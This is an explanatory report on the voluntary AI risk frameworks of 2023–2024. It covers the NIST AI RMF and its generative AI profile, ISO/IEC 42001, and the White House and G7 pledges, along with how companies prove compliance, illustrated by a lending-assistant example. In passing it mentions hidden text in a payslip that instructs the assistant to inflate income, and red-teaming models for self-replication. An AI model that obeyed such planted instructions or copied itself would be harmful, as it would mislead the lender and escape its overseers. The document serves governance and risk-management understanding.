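# Voluntary AI Safety Frameworks of 2023 and 2024 and Their Use as Benchmarks of Corporate Responsibility

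## What voluntary AI frameworks are and how a company can show it follows one

A voluntary AI framework is a published set of practices for managing the risks of artificial intelligence that no law obliges an organisation to follow. The best known date from between January 2023 and September 2024. They range from a 51-page international standard that an auditor can work through clause by clause to short lists of promises that companies made to a government. Companies now cite these documents to customers, investors and regulators as evidence that they handle AI responsibly. The strength of this evidence depends on which document a company follows and on who, if anyone, has checked that it does.

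Generative AI explains most of the timing of these frameworks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by July 2023 O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press were describing a surge of investment in tools that write human-like text and make images, followed by public fascination and worry. Legislatures had few rules ready. The European Union didn't adopt its AI Act until June 2024. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), the Act's first prohibitions applied only from February 2025, so it imposed no duties while the frameworks were being published. The US Congress had passed no general AI law. China was the main exception, with binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and, from August 2023, generative AI services for the public.

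Governments that did not want to wait for legislation asked companies to make voluntary commitments. In *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House announced pledges from seven companies and said that an executive order and bipartisan legislation would follow. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and the White House called the pledges "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

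Congress ordered an AI risk framework in a 2020 law, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, started work on it in 2021. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Final Risk Management Framework for Developing Trustworthy AI* (2023) notes that this was well before generative AI made headlines. Drafting took 18 months, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* counts more than 240 contributing organisations. The framework was released two months after ChatGPT, largely by coincidence.

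Voluntary frameworks have been filling in for binding law for longer than planned. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In a 2026 article for the think tank CEPA, Anda Bologa describes the United States as still relying on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance, and Britain as leaving AI to its existing regulators.

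### Four kinds of document

It helps to sort the documents by who wrote them and what the authors want from the reader.

Risk-management guidance comes from a technical agency and describes results that an organisation should aim for, but the organisation chooses how to achieve them. NIST wrote its framework, the leading example, for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. An organisation cannot pass or fail it, and NIST issues no certificate.

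A certifiable standard consists of requirements. The only one on the list below is ISO/IEC 42001, which the IEC (2023) published jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in December 2023. Both are non-governmental bodies in Geneva that bring experts together to agree on standards. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records by which it pursues an aim and checks its progress. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which defines the terms used in assessing conformity, describes an audit as measuring how far an organisation fulfils requirements set beforehand, so guidance that states only a general aim gives an auditor nothing specific to check.

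Codes of conduct and pledges come out of talks between governments and companies. Examples include the White House commitments, the code of the G7 group of large economies and the commitments made at the Seoul AI summit, all of which concern developers of the most advanced models. Companies have a reason to keep these promises because they make them publicly and can expect someone to notice if they break them. The G7 code, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (European Commission, 2023), also lists universities, civil-society groups and public bodies among those that may endorse it.

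The last kind is national guidance, which ministries and agencies write for organisations in their own country, many of which buy AI but don't build it. Japan, Singapore and Australia have each produced such guidance. Canada's code of September 2023 combines two kinds, because a ministry wrote it for one country but individual companies sign it.

| Date | Document | Issuer | Addressed to | Certification possible? |
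|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2023 | AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST (United States) | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | No |
| 21 July 2023 | Voluntary commitments, first round | White House, with seven companies | Leading AI developers | No |
| 12 September 2023 | Voluntary commitments, second round | White House, with eight more companies | Leading AI companies | No |
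| 27 September 2023 | Voluntary code of conduct on advanced generative AI | Government of Canada | Developers and managers of advanced generative AI systems | No |
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | G7 | Organisations developing the most advanced AI | No |
| 18 December 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Yes |
| 19 April 2024 | AI Guidelines for Business | Government of Japan | Developers, providers and business users | No |
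| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | United Kingdom and South Korea, with 16 companies | Developers of the most capable models | No |
| 30 May 2024 | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI | Singapore's media regulator and its AI Verify Foundation | Developers, deployers and policymakers | No |
| 26 July 2024 | Generative AI Profile of the NIST framework | NIST (United States) | Organisations that develop or use generative AI | No |
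| 5 September 2024 | Voluntary AI Safety Standard | Government of Australia | Australian organisations, chiefly deployers | No |

The addressees column lists two kinds of organisation. A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer uses one in its own work or offers it to others. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), the EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction, but calls a company that develops a system and sells it under its own name a "provider". Many companies are both developers and deployers. Google, for example, builds the Gemini models and uses them in its own products.

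A developer and a deployer can honestly show different things. A bank that offers its customers a purchased chatbot, for example, decides which subjects the chatbot may handle and when a human takes over. But the bank does not know how the developer trained the underlying model, and usually has no way to find out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of leading developers, argues that an audit of a company like the bank is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model the company depends on.

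### From a company's word to a regulator's inspection

A company that wants credit for following a framework has to give other people reason to believe it does. The ISO/IEC vocabulary classifies checks by the interest of whoever does them. A first-party check is one the organisation does itself or hires a consultant to do, since it controls the consultant. A second party, such as a buyer, has an interest as a user. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user.

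Independent checks are more believable, but independent checkers tend to have less access. Brundage and colleagues see this as the central difficulty. A company has inside knowledge but also a conflict of interest, while outsiders without that conflict often lack the information to judge the risk.

**Self-declaration** is the weakest proof because an organisation states that it follows a framework and nobody outside checks the claim. The company's own staff do any checking, and they can see everything, including the failed tests and the arguments about them, while the public sees only the statement. Self-declaration is the normal form of proof for the NIST framework, and Dhiman lists "self-attested alignment" as the evidence it produces. Some self-declarations are accurate, but a reader cannot tell which, and the people making them work under pressure. Brundage and colleagues describe developers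 who must judge whether a system is too risky to release while they compete to release it, and safety teams who face demands to narrow their tests or sign off early. As a warning from another industry, they cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, where commercial pressure overrode safety concerns under a regime that relied heavily on self-certification.

**A public report** improves on this because it contains claims specific enough for someone to contradict. AI developers mostly publish system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its tests and known risks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a version for cloud services. At the entry level of the scheme in its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a company fills in a standard questionnaire about how it applies a list of AI controls, with no outside audit. The company pays for the report and chooses its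 contents. Anyone may check it at their own expense, and a few groups, such as the non-profit SaferAI, grade developers' published safety policies. But Brundage and colleagues found that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test or enough information to tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some omissions are legitimate, since a detailed account of how a model might help someone build a weapon would itself be dangerous.

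**A customer's review** adds a checker that has something to lose and can stop buying, which gives a large buyer real leverage. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires every enrolled supplier to attest each year that it meets Microsoft's data protection rules, and gives it 90 days to do so. If a supplier misses the deadline, Microsoft's purchasing system marks it "Red" and blocks new orders. Microsoft may also ask for evidence to support particular answers. Suppliers that build or deploy AI systems must also either hire an independent assessor to check them against the AI part of the rules or submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

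Microsoft pays its own reviewers, and the supplier pays the assessor. The assessor's letter to Microsoft cannot contain reservations, so the supplier has to fix every failing before Microsoft sees the letter. This gets the failings fixed but hides from Microsoft how many there were. Few buyers have Microsoft's leverage, and a small firm that licenses a leading model has little hope of getting the developer to answer the firm's own questionnaire.

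**Certification**, as ISO defines it, is written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Private certification bodies issue the certificates, not ISO, and the company being audited pays them. Their auditors look at policies, records and risk assessments within an agreed scope (the products, sites and activities the certificate covers). An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically lasts three years, with a lighter audit each year in between.

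Accreditation is formal recognition, usually from a national accreditation body, that a certification body is competent to audit against a given standard. The UK Accreditation Service gave its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to the British Standards Institution in January 2026, two years after the standard came out. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO says that a certification body without it is not necessarily a bad one. A customer should still look for it, because otherwise the customer has only the certification body's word that it is competent.

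The weak point of auditing is how auditors are paid. Brundage and colleagues warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they audit, they can end up rubber-stamping, as the paper says happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. It lists alternatives, including payment by insurers, from a fund run by a regulator, or through an industry levy, but recommends none of them yet because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

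**Inspection by a regulator** is the strongest proof because the law lets regulators demand documents and punish a refusal. The ISO/IEC vocabulary nevertheless classes regulators who protect consumers as second parties, alongside buyers. The nearest example in AI is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Kyrychenko and colleagues report that developers who sign the EU's code of practice for such models agree to give the office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and to provide technical documentation on request. The Act's highest fines reach 7 per cent of a company's global turnover. Taxpayers fund the inspectors, and companies pay the cost of responding to them.

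A regulator inspects for compliance with the law, so it considers a voluntary framework only where some law gives the framework weight. Much of the closest government scrutiny of AI models so far has been testing done with the developers' consent rather than legal inspection. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its smaller US counterpart have tested models this way before release and found problems that developers then fixed.

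### A working process and a safe system

Most of these checks, especially certification, assess how an organisation works, not whether its AI is safe. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its rules require a bias test before each release and a named manager's signature on the result. An auditor finds the test report and the signature, and records that the process works. But the report may show that the software marks down qualified women, and the manager may have signed anyway because they judged the risk acceptable.

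The company in that story could still keep its certificate. As Dhiman points out, ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes and leaves context, contract or law to determine which risks are unacceptable. Standards bodies have acknowledged this kind of limit for years. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, from ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, an association of accreditation bodies, explains that a certificate for the older and much more common quality-management standard covers the management system, not the products, and does not imply that the products are superior. Bologa makes the same point about AI at CEPA, noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but that these do not guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate, that Claude cannot be misused or that Gemini is free of bias.

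Evidence about the system itself has to come from testing it. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators of leading models mostly study the model and seldom the company that develops it, and that most get no more access than an ordinary user. The researchers estimate that a few hundred people do this work full-time. A customer may therefore have a certificate that covers only the organisation and a test report that covers only the model.

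To close the gap, they propose audits that examine both, with four levels based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. Auditors at the lowest level still rely heavily on what the company tells them, while those at the highest could rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, and the top two are not yet technically feasible.

Process evidence has value because developers change their systems constantly, and a test result can mislead within days or weeks of an update. A rule that requires a new test after each significant change stays useful longer than any single result, and an auditor can check whether the company follows it.

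## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) deals almost entirely with process. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. Almost anyone can therefore use the framework, but a company's claim to follow it may mean very little for the same reason.

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which it passed as part of the annual defence bill. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency developed the framework through a formal request for information, a concept paper, two full drafts and three workshops. NIST received about 400 sets of comments and published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. The same day, it released a Playbook, which suggests practical steps for each part of the framework, and a roadmap of work still to do.

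NIST treats AI separately from other software because AI is harder to predict. Developers train it on data that may change over time, and its effects depend on the people around it as well as on the code. A program that does no harm in one office may do a good deal of harm in another where staff trust it too much.

### Seven characteristics of a trustworthy system

Suppose a mid-sized US lender wants to speed up its loan decisions. A software vendor offers an assistant built on a large language model licensed from an AI developer. The assistant reads an applicant's payslips, bank statements and employer's letter, and writes a one-page summary of income, debts and anything that looks wrong. One of the lender's underwriters reads the summary and decides whether to lend.

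The first half of the framework describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The lender needs the assistant to be valid and reliable, meaning it reports incomes correctly and still does so with next month's files. NIST treats this as the foundation for the rest. A safe system does not endanger life, health or property, which is a minor concern here. A secure and resilient system withstands attacks and recovers from faults. If the assistant is accountable and transparent, people can find out how the lender uses it and who is responsible for it. If it is explainable and interpretable, someone can say how it arrived at its summary and what the summary means for the loan. The last two characteristics, privacy-enhanced and fair with harmful bias managed, mean keeping bank statements confidential and making sure the assistant does not serve some groups of applicants worse than others.

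The framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict. For example, to check for bias, a lender needs information about its applicants, such as their ethnicity, that it would otherwise prefer not to hold. NIST does not rank the characteristics, and its roadmap lists guidance on such trade-offs as work still to be done.

### How the four functions work

The second half of the framework, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers the organisation's policies, roles and culture. Map means finding out what a particular system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure means testing for those risks and tracking them, and Manage means deciding what to do about them and responding when something fails.

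The functions are divided into 19 numbered categories, which contain 72 subcategories. For example, Govern 6 covers suppliers, and its subcategory Govern 6.2 begins, "Contingency processes are in place to handle failures or incidents". Nearly every subcategory describes a state of affairs in this way, and NIST does not prescribe what evidence would prove it.

NIST adds that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". An organisation may select only some subcategories. Once it has some governance in place, it may take the functions in any order, although NIST expects most users to start with Map. NIST has no official list of evidence, so the evidence in the lender's case is what a sensible reviewer would probably accept.

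The lender's board begins with Govern by adopting a short AI policy and making the chief risk officer answerable for the assistant. Under Govern 2.3, executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks" from AI. Good evidence of this would be minutes showing that a named executive approved the assistant and gave reasons. A policy that assigns the risk to "the business" would be poor evidence, because no particular person would have to answer for it.

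Govern 1.6 calls for a way to "inventory AI systems". The lender records the assistant's owner, vendor, model version and permitted uses in a new register. For Govern 1.1, a compliance lawyer lists the laws that apply. The main one is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending and entitles applicants to know why they were rejected. For Govern 6.2, the operations manager writes a plan for underwriting by hand if the vendor's service goes down.

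Under Map, the lender considers whether to use the assistant at all. The head of lending, an underwriter, the lawyer and an engineer write down its purpose, its users and the people it could harm. They also record that the vendor knows little about how the developer trained the model. NIST notes that people in charge of one part of an AI system's life cycle often cannot see the other parts. The group decides that the assistant may summarise documents but may not recommend approval or refusal. The head of lending then uses the group's notes to make what NIST calls an initial "go/no-go decision".

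The most important line in the file answers Map 1.5, which reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." The chief risk officer decides that the assistant may misstate monthly income by more than 5 per cent in at most one file in a hundred, and signs a page stating that limit and the reasons for it as evidence. A careful reviewer would also check that the officer signed before the tests began, though NIST doesn't ask for this.

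For the Measure function, the lender's analysts run the assistant on 400 closed loan files for which underwriters have already confirmed the income. Under Measure 1.3, the assessors should be either independent or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The lender's analysts qualify because the vendor built the assistant. Under Measure 2.3, they should show how the assistant performs in "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", so the sample includes crooked phone photographs of payslips as well as clean scans. They keep the files, the results and the model's version number.

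The assistant gets the income badly wrong in six files, or 1.5 per cent, which is over the limit. Five of the six errors fall among the 60 applicants who have more than one job. This matters for Measure 2.11, which covers fairness and bias, because people with several jobs may be disproportionately of one sex or ethnic group. Evidence for 2.11 would be a comparison of error rates across groups, including any too small to support a conclusion. Under Measure 1.1, the analysts also record what they could not test, such as whether underwriters will still open the original documents after six months of good summaries.

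For the Manage function, the results go to the chief risk officer. Manage 1.3 lists four possible responses to a serious risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. The officer could make underwriters confirm every income figure, seek an indemnity from the vendor, keep some applications away from the assistant, or raise the limit to 2 per cent and launch.

The officer chooses to exclude applicants with several jobs from the system. That leaves one error in 340 files, about 0.3 per cent. But the sample is small, and the true rate could still be above 1 per cent. NIST wants test results to include measures of uncertainty, so the analysts test a second sample before the officer signs the launch memo, which is the record for Manage 1.1.

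After the launch, Manage 2.4 calls for ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that does not behave as intended. The subcategory also covers who is responsible for doing this, so the lender names a shift manager who may turn the assistant off and keeps a log of a rehearsed shutdown. Measure 3.3 adds a way for rejected applicants to report a wrong figure and appeal.

An outsider with this file could work out who decided what, and on what evidence, but could not determine from the file or the framework whether 1 per cent was a reasonable limit.

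### The Generative AI Profile

Version 1.0 of the framework covers all kinds of AI, including statistical credit scoring, which long predates chatbots. President Biden's executive order on AI told NIST to write a companion for generative AI, and NIST published it on 26 July 2024 as NIST AI 600-1. The companion has the same main title as the framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), but its subtitle identifies it as the Generative AI Profile. A profile is a version of the framework fitted to one technology, sector or use. The government rescinded the order in January 2025, as Dhiman notes, but NIST still offers the profile.

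NIST identifies twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Some hardly concern a lender, and others affect its daily work.

| Risk area | What it covers | How it could affect the lender |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Hardly at all |
| Confabulation | False content that the system presents with confidence | A summary gives an income that appears in no document |
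| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, encouragement of self-harm or crime | Hardly at all |
| Data privacy | Leaks, misuse or correct guesses of personal data | Bank details turn up in another customer's summary |
| Environmental impacts | Energy and other resources that models use | Indirectly, through the developer |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Worse results for some groups, or output that is too uniform | More errors for applicants whose documents are not in English |
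| Human-AI configuration | Too much or too little trust in AI, or emotional attachment to it | Underwriters stop opening the original documents |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, including disinformation | Applicants submit convincing fake employers' letters |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on the AI itself | Hidden text in a payslip tells the assistant to report a higher income |
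| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets | Small, unless the lender publishes the output |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | Hardly at all |
| Value chain and component integration | Parts from other firms that nobody has traced or vetted | The vendor switches to a different model without notice |

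NIST limited the list to risks for which it had evidence at the time, and deliberately left out speculative ones that more advanced systems might bring. That choice was defensible in July 2024, but it has left the profile out of date. Companies now use AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, but the profile's suggested actions mention autonomous agents only once, in a list of security threats.

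Most of the document consists of 212 suggested actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. Each has a code that ties it to a subcategory. MS-2.5-003, for instance, is the third action for Measure 2.5, which is about showing that a system is valid and reliable. NIST lists the risks each action addresses and, for most subcategories, the kinds of work involved, such as development or procurement. A user can look up the actions for a particular risk, or look up a subcategory to see what generative AI adds to it.

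The profile offers actions for only 49 of the 72 subcategories. The public working group that shaped it concentrated on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure, and content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from). As a result, the profile has a lot on watermarks and digital signatures, which are of little use to a lender that wants accurate summaries. It has no actions under Govern 2.3, Map 1.5 or Manage 1.1, which cover executive responsibility, risk tolerance and the decision to proceed, so a lender that worked only from the profile would miss some of the most important decisions in the framework. NIST says it may add missing subcategories later.

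#### One risk from definition to action

Confabulation is NIST's word for what most people call hallucination, a term NIST avoids because some commenters objected that it attributes human traits to software. Language models confabulate because they predict the next word from patterns in their training data, and a likely next word can make a statement false. NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. A lender's AI assistant could fail in much the same way. Suppose an employer's letter gives a salary of $5,200 a month, but the assistant's summary lists $6,200 and cites a payslip that doesn't exist. An underwriter who trusts the citation may approve a loan that the applicant cannot repay.

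NIST tags 18 of the 212 actions with confabulation. The first is GV-1.3-002, under which an organisation sets minimum performance thresholds and includes them in its approval procedure. The lender's 1 per cent limit would satisfy this once it is in the lender's launch rules. Under MS-2.5-001, the lender should not draw broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests, which rules out relying on the vendor's sales demonstration. MS-2.5-003 covers checking the sources and citations in a system's output before and after launch. To follow it, the lender could have the assistant attach a page number to every figure and have an analyst check a sample of those pages each week.

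Under Manage, MG-4.1-002 covers monitoring after launch, and MG-4.3-002 covers recording errors, near misses and harm. If an underwriter spots the invented payslip before approving the loan, that is a near miss and belongs in the log. If the log shows that the error rate has risen above the limit, MG-3.2-009 applies, and the lender retires the model or has it retrained.

None of the 18 actions tagged with confabulation falls under Map, but two Map actions are clearly relevant. MP-2.3-001 is about comparing output with known facts, and MP-2.3-003 is about fact-checking. NIST tags both with information integrity only, so an analyst who filtered the list for confabulation would miss them.

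### What "aligned with NIST" can mean

The AI RMF has no certificate because NIST lets each organisation choose which subcategories to apply and has set no minimum, so an auditor would have no pass mark. Some subcategories could be audited individually. For example, an auditor could check whether a company has a register of its AI systems. A consultant may still review a company and write a favourable letter, but the letter is the consultant's opinion, based on criteria that the consultant or the client picked.

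Companies can therefore honestly say they are "aligned with NIST" after doing very different amounts of work. One company has used the names of the four functions as headings for an existing policy. Another has made a table matching its policies to the subcategories, which shows that the policies exist but not that anybody follows them. A more serious company has written its own profile, comparing its current practice with the practice it wants. NIST encourages this in its roadmap and suggests lending as one of the sectors that could use a profile. The lender in the example has gone further, because it has evidence about a particular system that it could show to someone else.

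A customer can learn more about a company's claim to follow the NIST framework by asking which systems the claim covers, which subcategories the company left out, and who outside the team has seen the evidence. The answers matter even more where the claim has legal force. Texas law, for example, names the framework, as did Colorado's original AI Act before the state replaced it in 2026.

### Should the framework set limits?

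NIST had good reasons not to set numerical limits. A 1 per cent error rate would be excellent for film recommendations but alarming for drug dose calculations. NIST intended the framework for organisations of every size and sector, and a single limit could not suit all of them. A small credit union, for example, can start with ten subcategories and add more later. Numerical limits would also go out of date, and NIST revises its guidance slowly.

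Measurement is another difficulty. In the profile, NIST refers to the "generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety". Companies' laboratory tests often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, and NIST warns that a model's score on an exam designed for people does not show that it is competent in the exam's subject. A national limit based on such tests would look more precise than it was.

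Suppose a second lender buys the same assistant, finds the same six errors in 400 files, and raises its error limit to 2 per cent. It documents the change, has an executive sign it, and launches the assistant. Its records are as complete as the first lender's, and it can say just as truthfully that it follows the framework. Under Measure 2.6, a system's remaining risk should not exceed the organisation's tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance and may do so after seeing the results.

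People harmed by errors, such as an applicant denied a loan because of an invented debt, have little say in setting the limit. Measure 1.3 provides for consulting affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the company decides both how much risk its applicants should bear and whether to ask them.

NIST recognised the gap in the roadmap it released with version 1.0, which listed guidance on setting reasonable risk tolerances and ways to measure whether the framework works among its top priorities. Outside researchers have since tried the framework in a simulation of consumer lending.

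The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, does not supply the missing limits either. In late 2026 it issued a guide for its examiners that covers AI in credit decisions. OCC (2026) suggests that controls should get stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology is. A basic program that can move money may need closer control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The lender's assistant falls somewhere between the two, since it only writes summaries, but these affect who gets a loan. The OCC calls its risk tiers illustrative and does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI, so a bank looking for an acceptable rate of invented incomes would have to rely on its examiner's judgement.

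The framework's lack of set risk limits is a much bigger problem for outsiders than for the company using it. A lender that sincerely wants to find its own mistakes has to choose a limit anyway, and the framework has it do so explicitly. A customer, investor or court learns almost nothing from a company's claim of alignment without seeing the limit it chose. Map 1.5 calls for the company to document its risk tolerance, so anyone with enough leverage can ask to see it. Outsiders have little reason to be impressed by a company that advertises its alignment but won't share that document.

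### The revision and NIST's newer drafts

Version 1.0 is still the current text, although NIST has been revising it. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST was still describing the revision as in progress in August 2026 and had published no new text by early December.

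The instruction affects few of the framework's 72 subcategories. None of the 72 uses the terms "misinformation" or "climate change." The clearest targets are Govern 3, the category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and its subcategory on diverse teams. Map 1.2, which mentions demographic diversity, may also change. The Generative AI Profile refers to misinformation more often, but the plan's instruction, as NIST reports it, mentions only the framework. Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, uses none of the listed terms, though NIST could still reword it. Whatever NIST decides, the lender would still have to check for discrimination, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not depend on the framework.

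On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. NIST intends the profile to point operators towards specific practices, which would make it more concrete than the framework. The concept note only announces the plan, so operators do not yet have a profile to align with.

Several other drafts from 2026 deal with the weak point in Measure, which is how to test. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). The draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, and NIST took comments on it until 6 October. The method could help the lender design a better test than 400 old files, but the lender would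 still have to set the pass mark. On 24 November NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift means how much better people perform a task with help from AI.

NIST is also catching up with the development of agents. In a bulletin of 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a draft catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, with a focus on agents and the defences against such attacks. Comments close on 18 December. A week earlier, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) had introduced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers both cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. It lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. This would directly benefit the lender, which can currently log an invented payslip but may have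 no agreed way to report it beyond its vendor to the model's developer.

Despite its similar name, the Cyber AI Profile, which NIST released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is a profile of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, not the AI Risk Management Framework, as the National Law Review explains. A company that follows it has dealt with the security risks of AI but could still have done nothing about bias.

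The "SI" in the recent titles stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now but complicates the vocabulary of companies' governance programmes. By the next day NIST had renamed its general AI page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*, while the AI Risk Management Framework kept its name in the menu below. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

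The OCC defines the new term "super intelligence" as covering the technologies that agencies previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. This definition includes the lender's summary-writing assistant. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds, so a newcomer could easily think NIST's latest drafts are about something that does not yet exist.

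## Developers' pledges to the White House and the G7 in 2023, and how they were checked

NIST wrote its framework for everyone and asked nobody to sign it. Six months later, the White House persuaded seven companies to make the same eight promises in public, so outsiders could at least ask whether each company had kept them. But the White House set up no process for checking, and the first comprehensive check came from four university researchers who relied on the companies' own publications.

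The G7 published a longer code of conduct in October 2023, which had no signatories. Since February 2025, companies have been able to file public reports on how they apply it.

### The eight commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House pledges, on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies followed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined on 26 July 2024, weeks after it unveiled its Apple Intelligence features. The White House called the pledges "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

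The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which gives the full text of the pledge, groups the promises under safety, security and trust. The first of the two safety promises was to have both staff and outsiders "red-team" the companies' models, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do. The companies agreed to give particular attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; the use of tools and physical systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as discrimination. The second promise was to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to set up or join a forum for common safety standards.

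The first security promise was to protect model weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The companies promised to limit access to staff who need the weights, watch for insider threats and store the weights securely. This promise covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so it stops applying once a company publishes a model's weights, as Meta does for many of its models. The second security promise was to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, either through a new bounty or prize or by adding AI to an existing bug bounty programme.

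The last four promises come under trust. The companies said they would mark AI-generated audio and images with a watermark or a record of origin, and provide a tool for checking whether their system had made a particular item. This promise did not cover text. They would publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests. They would research societal risks, protect privacy and children, and empower their trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse of a product. Finally, they would build AI to help with problems like climate change and cancer, and support education about AI.

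The companies intended their pledges to the White House to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The White House never specified whose regulations would count. A company could argue that the EU's AI Act has already released it from some of the pledges, although nobody has formally ended them. President Biden's executive order on AI, which built on the pledges, lasted only until January 2025.

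### Which models the pledges covered

In July 2023 the White House limited five of the eight commitments to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models at that frontier. No publicly available product was above it at the time, so these five commitments, on red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarks and public reports, applied only to future models. The other three, on information sharing, research and society's great problems, have no such limit.

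Three days after the announcement, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the limit excluded any new model no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently also narrower systems without GPT-4's breadth. It is also unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the date a company releases its model. The first reading would cover nearly every major model of the past two years, while the second would never cover a model from a company that always stays slightly behind the leader.

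The September text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers only models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the ...", whereas the July text set the threshold at the industry frontier. The White House probably changed the wording because few of the eight new signatories were close to that frontier. Salesforce, for example, might never have built a model covered by the July wording, but the September wording would cover any new model more powerful than its current best.

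The September wording could be looser for the leading developers. The July text compared a new model with released models, while the September text compares it with models the company has produced. On a literal reading, a developer that keeps its strongest model in-house could release a weaker one without any of the five promises applying to it.

The September text also adds qualifications that were absent in July. Companies pledge to red-team their models "consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", and to look at the five risk areas "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The second qualification is sensible for an image generator, which does not need to be tested for self-replication, but it also lets each company decide which risks are relevant.

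### How researchers scored the companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories, for a total of 480 judgements. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts, and ignored leaks and press coverage so that each company controlled its own score. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI and Firefly Image 3 for Adobe.

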